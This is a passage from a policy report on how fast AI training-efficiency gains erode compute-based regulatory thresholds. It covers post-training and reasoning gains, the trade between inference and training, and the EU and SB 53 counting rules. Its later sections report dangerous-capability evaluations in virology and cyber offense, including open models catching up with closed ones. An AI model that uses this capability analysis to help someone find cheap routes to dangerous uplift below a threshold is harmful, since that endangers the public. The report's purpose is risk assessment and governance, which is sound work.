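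Data written to teach particular skills could explain why benchmark studies find faster progress than Gundlach and colleagues do. Their experiments measure loss on a fixed body of web text, and a model trained on more mathematics problems doesn't necessarily predict web pages better. One of Gundlach's co-authors made a similar point in reply to Beren Millidge's post, saying that their results concern loss and don't show how much data contributed to capabilities. Ho, writing for Epoch AI, adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data explains that more easily than methods that need ever larger runs do.

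### Is steady exponential progress an illusion?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, used the first version of the LSTM experiments to argue against the idea of steady exponential progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he describes one very important invention, the Transformer, and one late correction, Chinchilla. He estimates that all other changes to the core learning method since 2018 add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year.

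To illustrate the problem, Byrnes imagines that developers switch to Transformers in 2018 and then only scale them up until 2025, while the advantage over LSTMs grows tenfold. He thinks the 2024 study's method would count this as continuing progress, which works out to 39% a year, although nobody had improved anything since 2018.

He puts other advances in separate categories. Better data matters, but he can't say how much. Engineers also work constantly to keep chips busy as clusters grow, which saves time and money without reducing the number of operations. These savings are limited because no chip can run at more than 100% of its capacity.

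As a check, Byrnes looks at nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. He suggests that this 600-fold fall could come from cheaper hardware (6×), better learning methods (5×), engineering (2.5×) and better data (8×). Only the learning methods and data reduce training compute as this report counts it, and together they give 40×, or 1.7× a year. The split is a guess, but the resulting rate is close to the 1.57× a year from the experiment at 10^19 FLOP.

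The replies to Byrnes weaken his argument in several places. One commenter, who listed many innovations from DeepSeek and Moonshot, wrote that the ablations covered about six innovations when the field had produced more than forty. A co-author of the LSTM paper answered that its coverage deliberately ended in 2023. The 10× estimate for everything since 2018 therefore depends partly on Byrnes's allowance for newer methods, which he increased after reading such comments.

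The same commenter pointed out that DeepMind's Gopher, from 2021, matched two open model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes replied that Gopher was trained on about 20 times as much text from books, so the difference might come from data. Either way, developers in the same period can differ tenfold in the compute they need to reach the same score, which makes any single trend line hard to trust.

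Another commenter doubted that the 2024 study would make the mistake in Byrnes's imaginary history. The study's dataset includes many models from after 2018, trained with different amounts of compute. If later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, the study should in principle find no progress. But compute and release date are so closely correlated that the study might not separate their effects.

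Others objected to leaving post-training out of the efficiency figures, since learning to reason also reduces the training compute needed for a given result. This objection is right for thresholds, because a regulator needs to know how fast the total compute requirement falls, whatever the cause. Byrnes makes a good case that the core learning method has improved slowly since 2018. Scher, whose direct measurements gave a median of 16× a year, replied that catch-up is very fast now and seems to have been slower a few years ago. Fast catch-up is compatible with slow progress in the core method if most of the gains come from data and post-training.

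### What scale dependence means for a threshold

The experiments imply different rates at different scales. Between Gundlach and colleagues' 2017 and 2023 compute budgets, the gain from the two scale-dependent changes grows about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. The last row below extends that trend to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which multiplies the 2023 total by about nine.

| Training compute | Period | Total gain | r | Tenfold time |
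|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 10^15 FLOP | 2012 to 2023 | 76× | 1.5× | 5.9 years |
| 10^19 FLOP (data and recipes) | 2019 to 2025 | 15× | 1.57× | 5.1 years |
| 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (extrapolated) | 2012 to 2023 | 3,360× | 2.1× | 3.1 years |
| 10^25 FLOP (extrapolated further) | 2012 to 2023 | about 31,000× | 2.6× | 2.4 years |

The last row is hypothetical, since nobody has trained an LSTM anywhere near that scale. It shows only that past improvements in methods could have reduced the compute needed much faster near the EU threshold than at the scale of a university laboratory. None of the four rates is a forecast, because each compares newer methods with those of 2012 or 2019. Even if the 2.6× were exact, it wouldn't guarantee that future methods will need less compute than those developers use today.

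If future gains also grow with compute, the compute required for a capability will fall quickly at first and then more slowly. A new method might cut the required compute by a factor of 8 when the capability needs 10^24 FLOP, but only by a factor of 2 once it needs 10^20 FLOP. The formula with a constant r would then be roughly right for the fall from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP, but it would overstate how quickly the requirement falls to amounts that a small company or an individual could afford. Gains from data filtering have the opposite effect because they are largest in small runs.

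Forethought's 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that a ban on training runs above a fixed size would stay effective for longer if most efficiency improvements help only in large runs, because developers under the cap would then improve more slowly than the usual estimate of 3× a year. This slowdown would be smaller under the EU and Californian thresholds, which don't stop anyone from training above them. Leading developers can keep finding methods that work at 10^26 FLOP, and others can use those methods just below the threshold or distil the resulting models.

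Josephson, who worked on the two-group comparison, notes that compute-independent gains make a threshold hard to set because capabilities can still improve below it. A regulator who wants to know how long a threshold will last should therefore measure r on models trained near that threshold, using the best current methods as the baseline. The direct comparisons since 2023 come closest to doing this, and they show faster rates than any in the table.

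## How much training compute do post-training and longer reasoning replace?

Post-training and longer reasoning may explain much of the gap between the experiments with small training runs and the direct comparisons. After pre-training, a developer can fine-tune a model on a small set of chosen examples, apply reinforcement learning, connect the model to tools such as a web browser, or let it reason longer before answering. Any of these can raise a model's score to a level that would otherwise require a much larger training run.

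### Single techniques in 2023

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) expresses such improvements as compute-equivalent gains, meaning multiples of training compute. It uses scores from published papers rather than new experiments. In one of these papers, researchers trained a verifier, a copy of the model that rates proposed solutions to mathematics problems. The original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. A model with 6 billion parameters and a verifier beat a model with 175 billion parameters without one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger model took 26 times as much training compute, so the gain was at least 26×.

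| Technique | Gain | Extra training, as a share of pre-training | Inference compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | over 20× on facts, mathematics and dates; none on translation | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9× on several tests | none | 10× |
| Choosing among 100 solutions with a verifier | over 26× on mathematics | 0.05% | 200× |
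| Running the model as an agent that plans, tests and retries | over 10× on programming | none | 80× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5× on science; over 67× on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Training on human examples and ratings | over 3,900× at following instructions; none on many language tests | 0.3% | unchanged |

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the study, puts the usual gain at 5× to 30× on relevant benchmarks.

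The largest figures are the least informative. The 3,900× gain was measured on the same task the developers trained the model to do. A huge gain can also mean that extra pre-training hardly helps with a task, so that almost any useful technique looks equivalent to an enormous training run. Researchers also tend to report the tests on which their technique does best. The figure for step-by-step reasoning is probably too high, because the large model in that comparison was trained on too little data for its size. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

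As with improvements in pre-training, the separate gains probably don't multiply. Davidson and colleagues suspected that returns diminish as developers add more techniques for the same task. Some techniques, such as training on human ratings, were already standard by 2023, so developers can't gain from them again.

### What learning to reason was worth

OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, in September 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training GPT-4o, o1's likely predecessor, would have needed to match o1. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the training compute and scores of OpenAI's earlier models, found the point on the curve with o1's score, and divided the compute at that point by GPT-4o's. On the science questions in GPQA, the estimate was about 9×.

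The gains ranged from 1× to 100× across three science and mathematics benchmarks and several pairs of models, with a central estimate of around 10×. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the models' training compute. A 10× gain for 20% more compute is a net saving of about 8×.

The gain was small on some tasks. Reasoning models did hardly any better on GeoBench, which tests how well a model can guess where a photo was taken, or on a test of creative fiction. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing. About a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg checked showed essentially no improvement. Ho and Berg suggest that reasoning helps most where a computer can easily check the answer, as in mathematics, because that gives a clear signal for training. Most benchmarks consist of such tasks, so the average gain across benchmarks probably overstates the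 gain on other tasks.

Some of the training compute saved is offset by extra compute at inference. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which allowed Ho and Berg to separate the effects of training and longer reasoning. They assumed that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, and found that the two effects contributed about equally. A total gain of 10× would therefore mean roughly 3× from each. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer, and even without it the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one. The gain that required no extra inference compute was therefore probably below 3×.

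Reasoning models also benefit from tools. On a difficult exam covering 100 fields, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 17.7% with tools, more than three percentage points higher than without them, according to *Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, transformed the industry*.

### The rising cost of reinforcement learning

Early reasoning models improved a lot with little extra training because developers had used so little compute for reinforcement learning. Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) estimates how the gains change as developers use more. It draws on two graphs OpenAI published when it announced o1, which plot the model's score on a mathematics exam against reinforcement learning compute and against inference compute. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reinforcement learning compute raised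 it only from 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute.

Ord combined this with earlier estimates that 1,000 times more inference is worth about 100 times more pre-training. Together, they imply that matching 100 times more pre-training would take a million times more reinforcement learning, so each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning is worth only about 2.2 times more pre-training. The table shows the resulting efficiency at different starting points.

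| Reinforcement learning, as a share of pre-training | Increase in total training compute | Equivalent increase in pre-training | Net gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| from 1% to 10% | 1.09× | 2.2× | 2.0× |
| from 10% to 100% | 1.8× | 2.2× | 1.2× |
| from 100% to 1,000% | 5.5× | 2.2× | 0.4× |

In the last row, the developer would do better to spend the compute on more pre-training. Simply scaling up reinforcement learning therefore stops reducing the total training compute needed once reinforcement learning uses about as much compute as pre-training.

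Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes, so Ord had to read the slopes from a few unlabelled points. It also cites a comparison in which a newer reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of an older one. These are good reasons not to rely on the 10,000× figure. But even if the slope doubled, the last row of the table would rise only to about 0.8×.

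Better methods can also raise the highest performance a model can reach through reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) describes the share of problems solved as an S-curve with three parameters: the ceiling it approaches, how efficiently compute moves the model towards that ceiling, and the compute at the curve's midpoint. Some methods that look better in small runs turn out worse in large ones. If a new method performs above the old one's ceiling, no amount of compute would let the old method match it, so the compute-equivalent gain is undefined. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, treats reinforcement learning as an important change that can't really be expressed as an efficiency gain.

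Developers had moved well down the table by 2025. Ord thinks it plausible that reinforcement learning added about 1% to o1's training compute and about 10% to its successor o3's. In July 2025, xAI showed a chart in which Grok 4's reinforcement learning used as much compute as its pre-training. Ord thought in October that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind. GPT-5 used less total training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model.

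The shift continued in 2026. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that the leading laboratories were focused on scaling reinforcement learning and were getting major gains from it. The coding company Cursor disclosed that its Composer 1.5 used more compute for reinforcement learning than for pre-training the base model, according to *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied.

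A developer's spending on chips can overstate reinforcement learning's share of training compute. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pre-training but only 5% to 20% in reinforcement learning. At the midpoints of these ranges, a chip performs half as many operations per hour in reinforcement learning as in pre-training. If a developer split chip time equally between the two stages, reinforcement learning would add only 50% to pre-training FLOP.

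### Trading training for inference

By Ord's figure, 1,000 times more inference can replace 100 times more training. At that rate, a model trained with 1/k as much compute needs about k^1.5 times as much inference to reach the same result.

Suppose a model trained with 10^26 FLOP solves a problem in 1,000 tokens. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need about 32,000. But the smaller training run produces a smaller model. If developers increase parameters and data equally, as the Chinchilla paper recommends, the smaller model has about 3.2 times fewer parameters and uses about 3.2 times less compute per token. It therefore needs a tenth of the training compute but about ten times as much inference compute to solve the problem.

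*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) uses a model by Villalobos and Atkinson that has the same one-for-one trade. In that model, doubling training compute while halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. This is only weak support for Ord's exchange rate, because Villalobos and Atkinson published their work through Epoch AI, one of Ord's two sources for it.

Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how many answers the user wants. With typical amounts of training data, the larger model would have about 830 billion parameters and use about 1.7 × 10^15 FLOP per answer, while the smaller would have about 260 billion and use about 1.7 × 10^16. The 9 × 10^25 FLOP saved in training would cover the extra inference for about six billion answers. A company that serves a billion people could use that up within days. Someone who wants a few thousand answers to help plan an attack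 would use only a tiny fraction of it, so the extra inference compute does little to prevent that kind of misuse of a model trained below a threshold.

More inference can replace training compute only within limits. For example, a hundred candidate chemical procedures are of little use to someone who can't tell which are correct. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyses a simplified mathematical model in which a system draws many candidate answers and selects one by its estimated quality. In this model, more inference was better than more training when the quality estimates were good and the task was easy enough, but the advantage shrank as tasks became harder.

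The gains from longer reasoning are also limited. In Ord's examples, 100 times more inference typically raises a model's score on a test from 20% to 80%, and some models level off sooner. At his exchange rate, 100 times more inference is equivalent to about 22 times more training compute. Epoch AI adds that a model can't do some tasks, however long it reasons, without further reinforcement learning. Longer reasoning could therefore give a model trained below the EU threshold a capability that would otherwise require training compute just above the Californian one, but only if the smaller model can already do the task some of the time.

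Developers who expect users to pay for more inference have reason to change how they train. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds the compute used for repeated attempts to the usual scaling law. For a model with N parameters, k attempts take about 2Nk operations for each token served, so a model half the size can make twice as many attempts with the same compute. The best choice is then a much smaller model trained on far more text than the Chinchilla recipe recommends. Training it can take as much compute as training the larger model, so parameter count becomes a worse guide to what a model can do.

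### The falling price of a fixed result

The inference needed for a given result is itself getting cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, combined old price lists with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. They covered April 2024 to October 2025 and fitted the equation

log(price) = β0 + β1 × logit(score) + β2 × t

Price here is the cost of running the whole benchmark, logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), and t is time in years. The price of a fixed score then falls by a factor of e^(−β2) a year. Measuring the whole benchmark matters because a reasoning model can cost less per token and still cost more per answer.

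The main results include only models that improved on earlier ones in price or score:

| Benchmark | Annual fall in price | 90% interval | Open-weight models only | Open-weight models, after removing cheaper hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3× | 2.4× to 11.5× | 4.6× | 3.2× |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7× | 5.3× to 25.9× | 4.7× | 3.3× |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7× | 0.7× to 32× | too few models | too few models |

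Gundlach and colleagues summarise the overall fall in price as 5× to 10× a year. They used open-weight models to remove the effect of competition, since any company can host such a model and this keeps prices close to running costs. After also adjusting for a 30% annual fall in hardware costs, they attribute the remaining fall of about 3× a year to better algorithms. The intervals for that figure run from about 1.4× to 8×.

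Prices fell much faster at high scores. On GPQA, they fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest score band and 1.7 in the lowest. But the total cost of testing new models stayed flat or rose, because the best models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Epoch AI gives a similar example from FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to solve about 27% of them, and in December GPT-5.2 needed 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total price fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

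These rates are related to r, the annual fall in training compute, but don't measure it directly. If the whole 3× fall in price came from using models with a third as many parameters, and developers reduced the training data in proportion, training compute would fall about 9× a year. In practice, developers train small models on far more data than that, and some of the fall in price comes from shorter reasoning or better serving software. The price data are therefore compatible with an r well below 9.

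### Which of this compute counts?

Both laws count post-training compute, but the EU's rule is broader. *California SB 53* (2025) counts the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers should generally count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision.

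Under the guidelines, developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic data (text that a model generates for training) unless the data are public. This includes the compute for samples they discard. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. If the generating model and the model in training each have P parameters, and each sample has T tokens, generation takes 100 × 2PT = 200PT operations and training takes 10 × 6PT = 60PT. Leaving out generation would reduce the total from 260PT to 60PT, a factor of more than four.

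The same arithmetic applies to reinforcement learning, in which a model may make many attempts for each one it learns from. The guidelines' annex on counting compute doesn't mention reinforcement learning, but the general rule almost certainly covers these attempts. SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning but not synthetic data, so it is less clear whether a Californian developer must count the compute used to generate data separately for fine-tuning.

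| Compute | EU guidelines | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | counts | counts |
| Reinforcement learning | counts under the general rule | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts, including discarded samples | not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Training a reward model or verifier | doesn't count | not mentioned |
| Training a teacher for distillation | doesn't count | not mentioned |
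| Safety tests and exploratory experiments | don't count | not mentioned |

Some companies want less compute to be counted. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief*, from an association of leading developers, argues for leaving out versions of a model that the developer discards. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asks the Commission to stop requiring developers to track compute for synthetic data, partly because they rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training run. Because reinforcement learning and synthetic data now take so much compute, these exclusions could lower the total substantially.

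Counting post-training compute toward a threshold helps most when post-training uses a lot of compute. A model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training and the same amount of reinforcement learning exceeds the EU threshold, although neither stage would on its own. Counting helps very little with techniques that use little compute. A tool or verifier that adds 0.1% to the total can raise capability as much as a 20-fold increase in pre-training, and prompting adds nothing to the total.

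Other companies can apply these techniques to a model after its release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Every technique that Davidson and colleagues reviewed used about 10% of the original training compute or less.

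### A jump or a faster rate?

A new technique can reduce the compute requirement once, or it can start a series of further improvements. If it brings a single gain of g and other progress continues at r a year, the requirement after t years is

C(t) = C0 × r^(−t) / g

If the training compute requirement falls by a factor of 3 each year (r = 3), a technique that cuts it once by a further factor of 10 (g = 10) brings it below any given threshold 2.1 years earlier. The requirement still halves every 7.6 months after that cut. If the technique instead raised r from 3 to 10, the requirement would halve every 3.6 months from then on.

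A one-time jump can look like a faster rate of progress when the data cover only a few years. In Scher's most reliable series, the compute needed to match GPT-4's level fell about 9× a year over 28 months, or about 170-fold in total. If learning to reason accounted for a single tenfold reduction, the remaining 17-fold reduction would be about 3.4× a year, with a halving time of seven months instead of less than four. This correction is speculative, since Ho and Berg measured the tenfold gain on other tests, but it would remove most of the difference between the direct measurements and the slower statistical estimates.

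A jump in post-training, unlike ordinary improvements in pre-training, can also affect models that already exist. Suppose someone finds a technique that needs little compute but improves a model as much as a 10× increase in training compute would. Every suitable open-weight model trained with at least a tenth of the compute previously required for a capability could then gain it at once, and the regulator would have no new training run to notice.

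The leading models' scores look more like a change in the rate of improvement than a single jump, which would have raised the scores but left the slope afterwards the same. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that the best score on its index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, a change that came roughly when reasoning models appeared. But these scores also reflect growing compute budgets, and the acceleration wasn't universal. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that it was concentrated in mathematics and programming. One measure, based on programming tasks that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

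A jump can also be spread over years. Ord estimates that developers had scaled reinforcement learning up about a millionfold by October 2025 while at most doubling their total training compute. That produced a series of large gains from what may have been a single opportunity, and developers can't repeat it with so small an increase in total compute. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, made a related point in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* when he described pre-training as "waiting for reasoning to catch up to log-linear returns".

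Better methods could still keep the halving time short after that opportunity is gone. Davidson and colleagues thought choosing the most common of many answers was probably a one-time gain, because a much better way to choose may not exist. But they expected tools, agents and fine-tuning data to keep improving. Epoch AI also expects progress from better reinforcement-learning tasks and from models that need fewer tokens to reach the same answer. How much these improvements add each year is unknown, because no study has yet measured r for post-training separately over several years.

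## Do dangerous capabilities become cheaper as fast as benchmark scores?

The usual estimates of training efficiency gains, roughly 3× to 10× a year, come from text prediction, general benchmarks and software tasks. Governments set compute thresholds because of narrower dangers, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. If the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls at a different rate, forecasts based on general benchmarks will be wrong about when models below the threshold gain them.

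None of the studies behind the usual rates measured a dangerous ability directly. To apply Scher's direct method to a dangerous ability, researchers would need many models' scores on one fixed test and each model's training compute. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, already publishes the scores on a dashboard covering nine companies and more than three years. The dashboard includes a Bio Capabilities Index built with the same method as Epoch AI's general index. Combining those scores with compute estimates would give a first value of r for biology.

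That value would still be rough. Testers mostly choose leading models, while r depends on the smallest model that reaches a score, so the data would probably make the fall look slower than it is. Refusals also hide ability; Anthropic's Opus 4 refused over 90% of one SecureBio test. The method also works only for tests with fixed questions and automatic grading. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* puts such tests at about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

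### Biology

The best-known test is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about laboratory problems, many with images. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions matched to their specialities. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024. OpenAI's o3 later scored 43.8%, better than 94% of the experts.

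OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the much smaller open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, scored above the human average on a related set of 350 virology questions, though below o3. Training it took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at 16-bit precision, so the training run would have used 7.5 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed and perhaps 1 to 3 × 10^24 in practice. Google hasn't published the training compute of Gemini 1.5 Pro, so comparing it with gpt-oss-120b gives a delay of 18 months but no value of r.

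Comparing DeepSeek's R1 with OpenAI's o3 allows a rough guess. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical know-how that is hard to find in print. The May 2025 version of R1, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, did about as well. If OpenAI built o3 on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI assumes for o1, o3 took at least 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. R1 would then have come close to o3 with about a tenth of the compute, within weeks of o3's release. That is as quick as the fastest catch-ups on general benchmarks. But o3 may not have been the first model at that level, so these two models aren't enough to estimate an annual rate.

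Results from 2026 show that the gap depends on the kind of knowledge. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares the company's open-weight model, Beam, with twelve other open models on SecureBio's tests. Its table also includes the scores SecureBio measured in April 2026 for a pre-release version of OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5.

| Test | Expert reference | Beam | Best open model | GPT-5.5 |
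|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (routine laboratory work) | 33% | 49% | 59% | 56% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (work with dangerous pathogens) | 31% | 61% | 61% | 65% |
| World-Class Biology (knowledge few specialists have) | 14% | 38% | 48% | 53% |

By November, the best open model had passed GPT-5.5 on routine laboratory work and come close on pathogens, but none of the thirteen open models had matched GPT-5.5's April score on rare knowledge. Closed models had also improved. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's June model scored 68% on World-Class Biology. Reflection AI used three open models to grade that test, so its scores may not be strictly comparable with SecureBio's, but grading alone is unlikely to explain a 20-point gap.

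Beam also shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model is above a threshold. It uses 23.4 billion parameters for each token and trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training. Reflection AI then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 GB300 chips for four weeks. Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5% to 20% of their peak speed during reinforcement learning. At a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second per chip, this stage would have added 3 × 10^24 to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the total could be on either side of the EU threshold.

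### Rare knowledge and filtered data

Rare knowledge might resist efficiency progress because a model can apply one general method of reasoning to many problems but has to store each arbitrary fact. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tested this with 1,400 questions on facts of increasing obscurity, such as the founding years of little-known institutions. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of a model's parameter count. Across 100 open models, accuracy at a given size rose by only 0.13 percentage points a month between older and newer models, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. By one estimate, the density of general skills per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If rare facts had become compressible at the same rate, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month.

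How often a subject appears in the training data matters too. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references existed. For the main analysis, they fitted the equation

quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ is an S-shaped function. The two variables explained 60% of the variation across 16 models, and 74% to 94% within single model families. In the middle of the curve, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 within the Llama family, and a tenfold increase in scholarly works raised it by about 0.08. If a topic had a tenth as many scholarly works, a model would therefore need roughly 2.3 times as many parameters to recall it equally well.

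This limit applies to parameters, but a compute threshold counts operations. Li found that the total number of parameters in mixture-of-experts models predicted factual knowledge better than the number used for each token, yet only the per-token number enters the formula for training compute. Beam has 501 billion parameters, and using all of them for every token would have required 21 times as much pre-training compute on the same text. Developers can therefore add capacity for rare facts without a matching rise in FLOP, at least until such designs reach their limits. A model with a web browser can also look up published facts that it doesn't store.

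Unpublished know-how is harder to look up. OpenAI tested whether models could find the error in laboratory procedures that scientists had never published or had altered from published versions. Every model, including o3, scored below 36.4%, the level of a scientist at the 80th percentile. It would be risky to assume that the compute needed to help with such procedures falls tenfold a year.

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) suggests that this can be an important safeguard for open-weight models, but it is still unclear how well it works in larger models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) found that gpt-oss-120b did about as well on biology as its general ability predicted, even though OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets. The filter may have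 been too mild, or the remaining text may have been enough for the model to learn the material.

Filtering slows the loss of coverage only if every capable developer does it. Reflection AI removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content from Beam's training text but postponed filters tailored to particular harms until future models. Beam scored highest of the thirteen open models on the pathogen test, although the top five were within one point of each other.

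### Specialised biological models and the 10^23 line

Some biological models learn from DNA or protein sequences and can be useful with far less training compute than a general language model. The 2023 US executive order set a general threshold of 10^26 operations and a threshold a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A thousand A100 chips running at half speed could perform 10^23 operations in just over a week.

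A separate threshold makes sense because the general one is almost uninformative about such models. A protein model trained with 10^24 FLOP could be among the most capable of its kind, while a general model trained with the same compute would be unremarkable. The compute at which a dangerous ability first appears, C0 in the earlier formula, therefore differs between the two kinds of model, and r may differ as well. Competitors can also follow quickly in biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Winter 2025–2026* reports that an open-source competitor to AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's model of protein structure, appeared six months after it.

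A lack of data may hold back companies trying to catch up more than a lack of compute does. NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) warns that advanced abilities could become concentrated in well-funded companies if progress comes to depend on private datasets. In that case, rivals might not match a leading model even with ten times its compute, and a company with unusual data might train a dangerous model with well under 10^23 FLOP. Filtering the training data is not a reliable safeguard for these models either, since Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* reports that the removed knowledge can persist or be recovered.

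The word "primarily" left another gap, because a general language model trained mostly on ordinary text was subject to the 10^26 threshold even if it could operate specialised biological tools. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol did better than any earlier model on every protein-design task it did not refuse. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from their papers, it recovered an average of 82% of the original performance. A general model and a small biological one can thus be more capable together than either is alone, but a threshold counts their training compute separately.

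### Cyberattacks

Cyber skill seems to follow general ability more closely than skill with dangerous pathogens does. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, suggested that offensive cyber skill may be a by-product of broader gains in autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026). Developers work hard on coding because customers pay for it, and this improves their models' hacking skills even when they don't intend it to. They have much less commercial reason to train a model for work with dangerous pathogens.

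The delays fit this explanation. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind. Open models trailed by six to ten months in 2025. For general ability, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months.

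Open models seem to have more trouble matching closed models on longer operations. AISI also tests models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours for a human expert. One closed model completed it in 2 of 10 attempts in April 2026. GLM-5.2 kept pace with an earlier closed model up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it almost seven months behind. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such networks, and because a model may stall for lack of one particular skill rather than an inability to carry out a long plan.

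ExploitBench, another demanding test, gives similar results. It measures whether models can turn 41 recent flaws in browser software into working attacks. According to *Sovereign by necessity* (2026), British and American government testers found in July 2026 that the open model Kimi K3 scored 32%, up from 24% for the previous best open model. The leading closed models were still well ahead.

Narrow training can make up much of the difference on short tasks. A version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI trained on hacking contests came within three percentage points of o3 on professional-level contests it hadn't seen. But neither model completed any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks, even with hints. Tools also matter. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, a system that specialists had spent months designing found all nine targets, while a model working on its own found none. Anyone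 can copy such a system once its designers publish it.

None of these results gives r for cyberattacks, because AISI doesn't report training compute. The prices it does report are only a loose guide. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed model Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both solved every time. *Who Does Withholding Delay* (2026) adds that a gap between release dates isn't the same as the time an attacker has to wait for a usable substitute.

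### Persuasion

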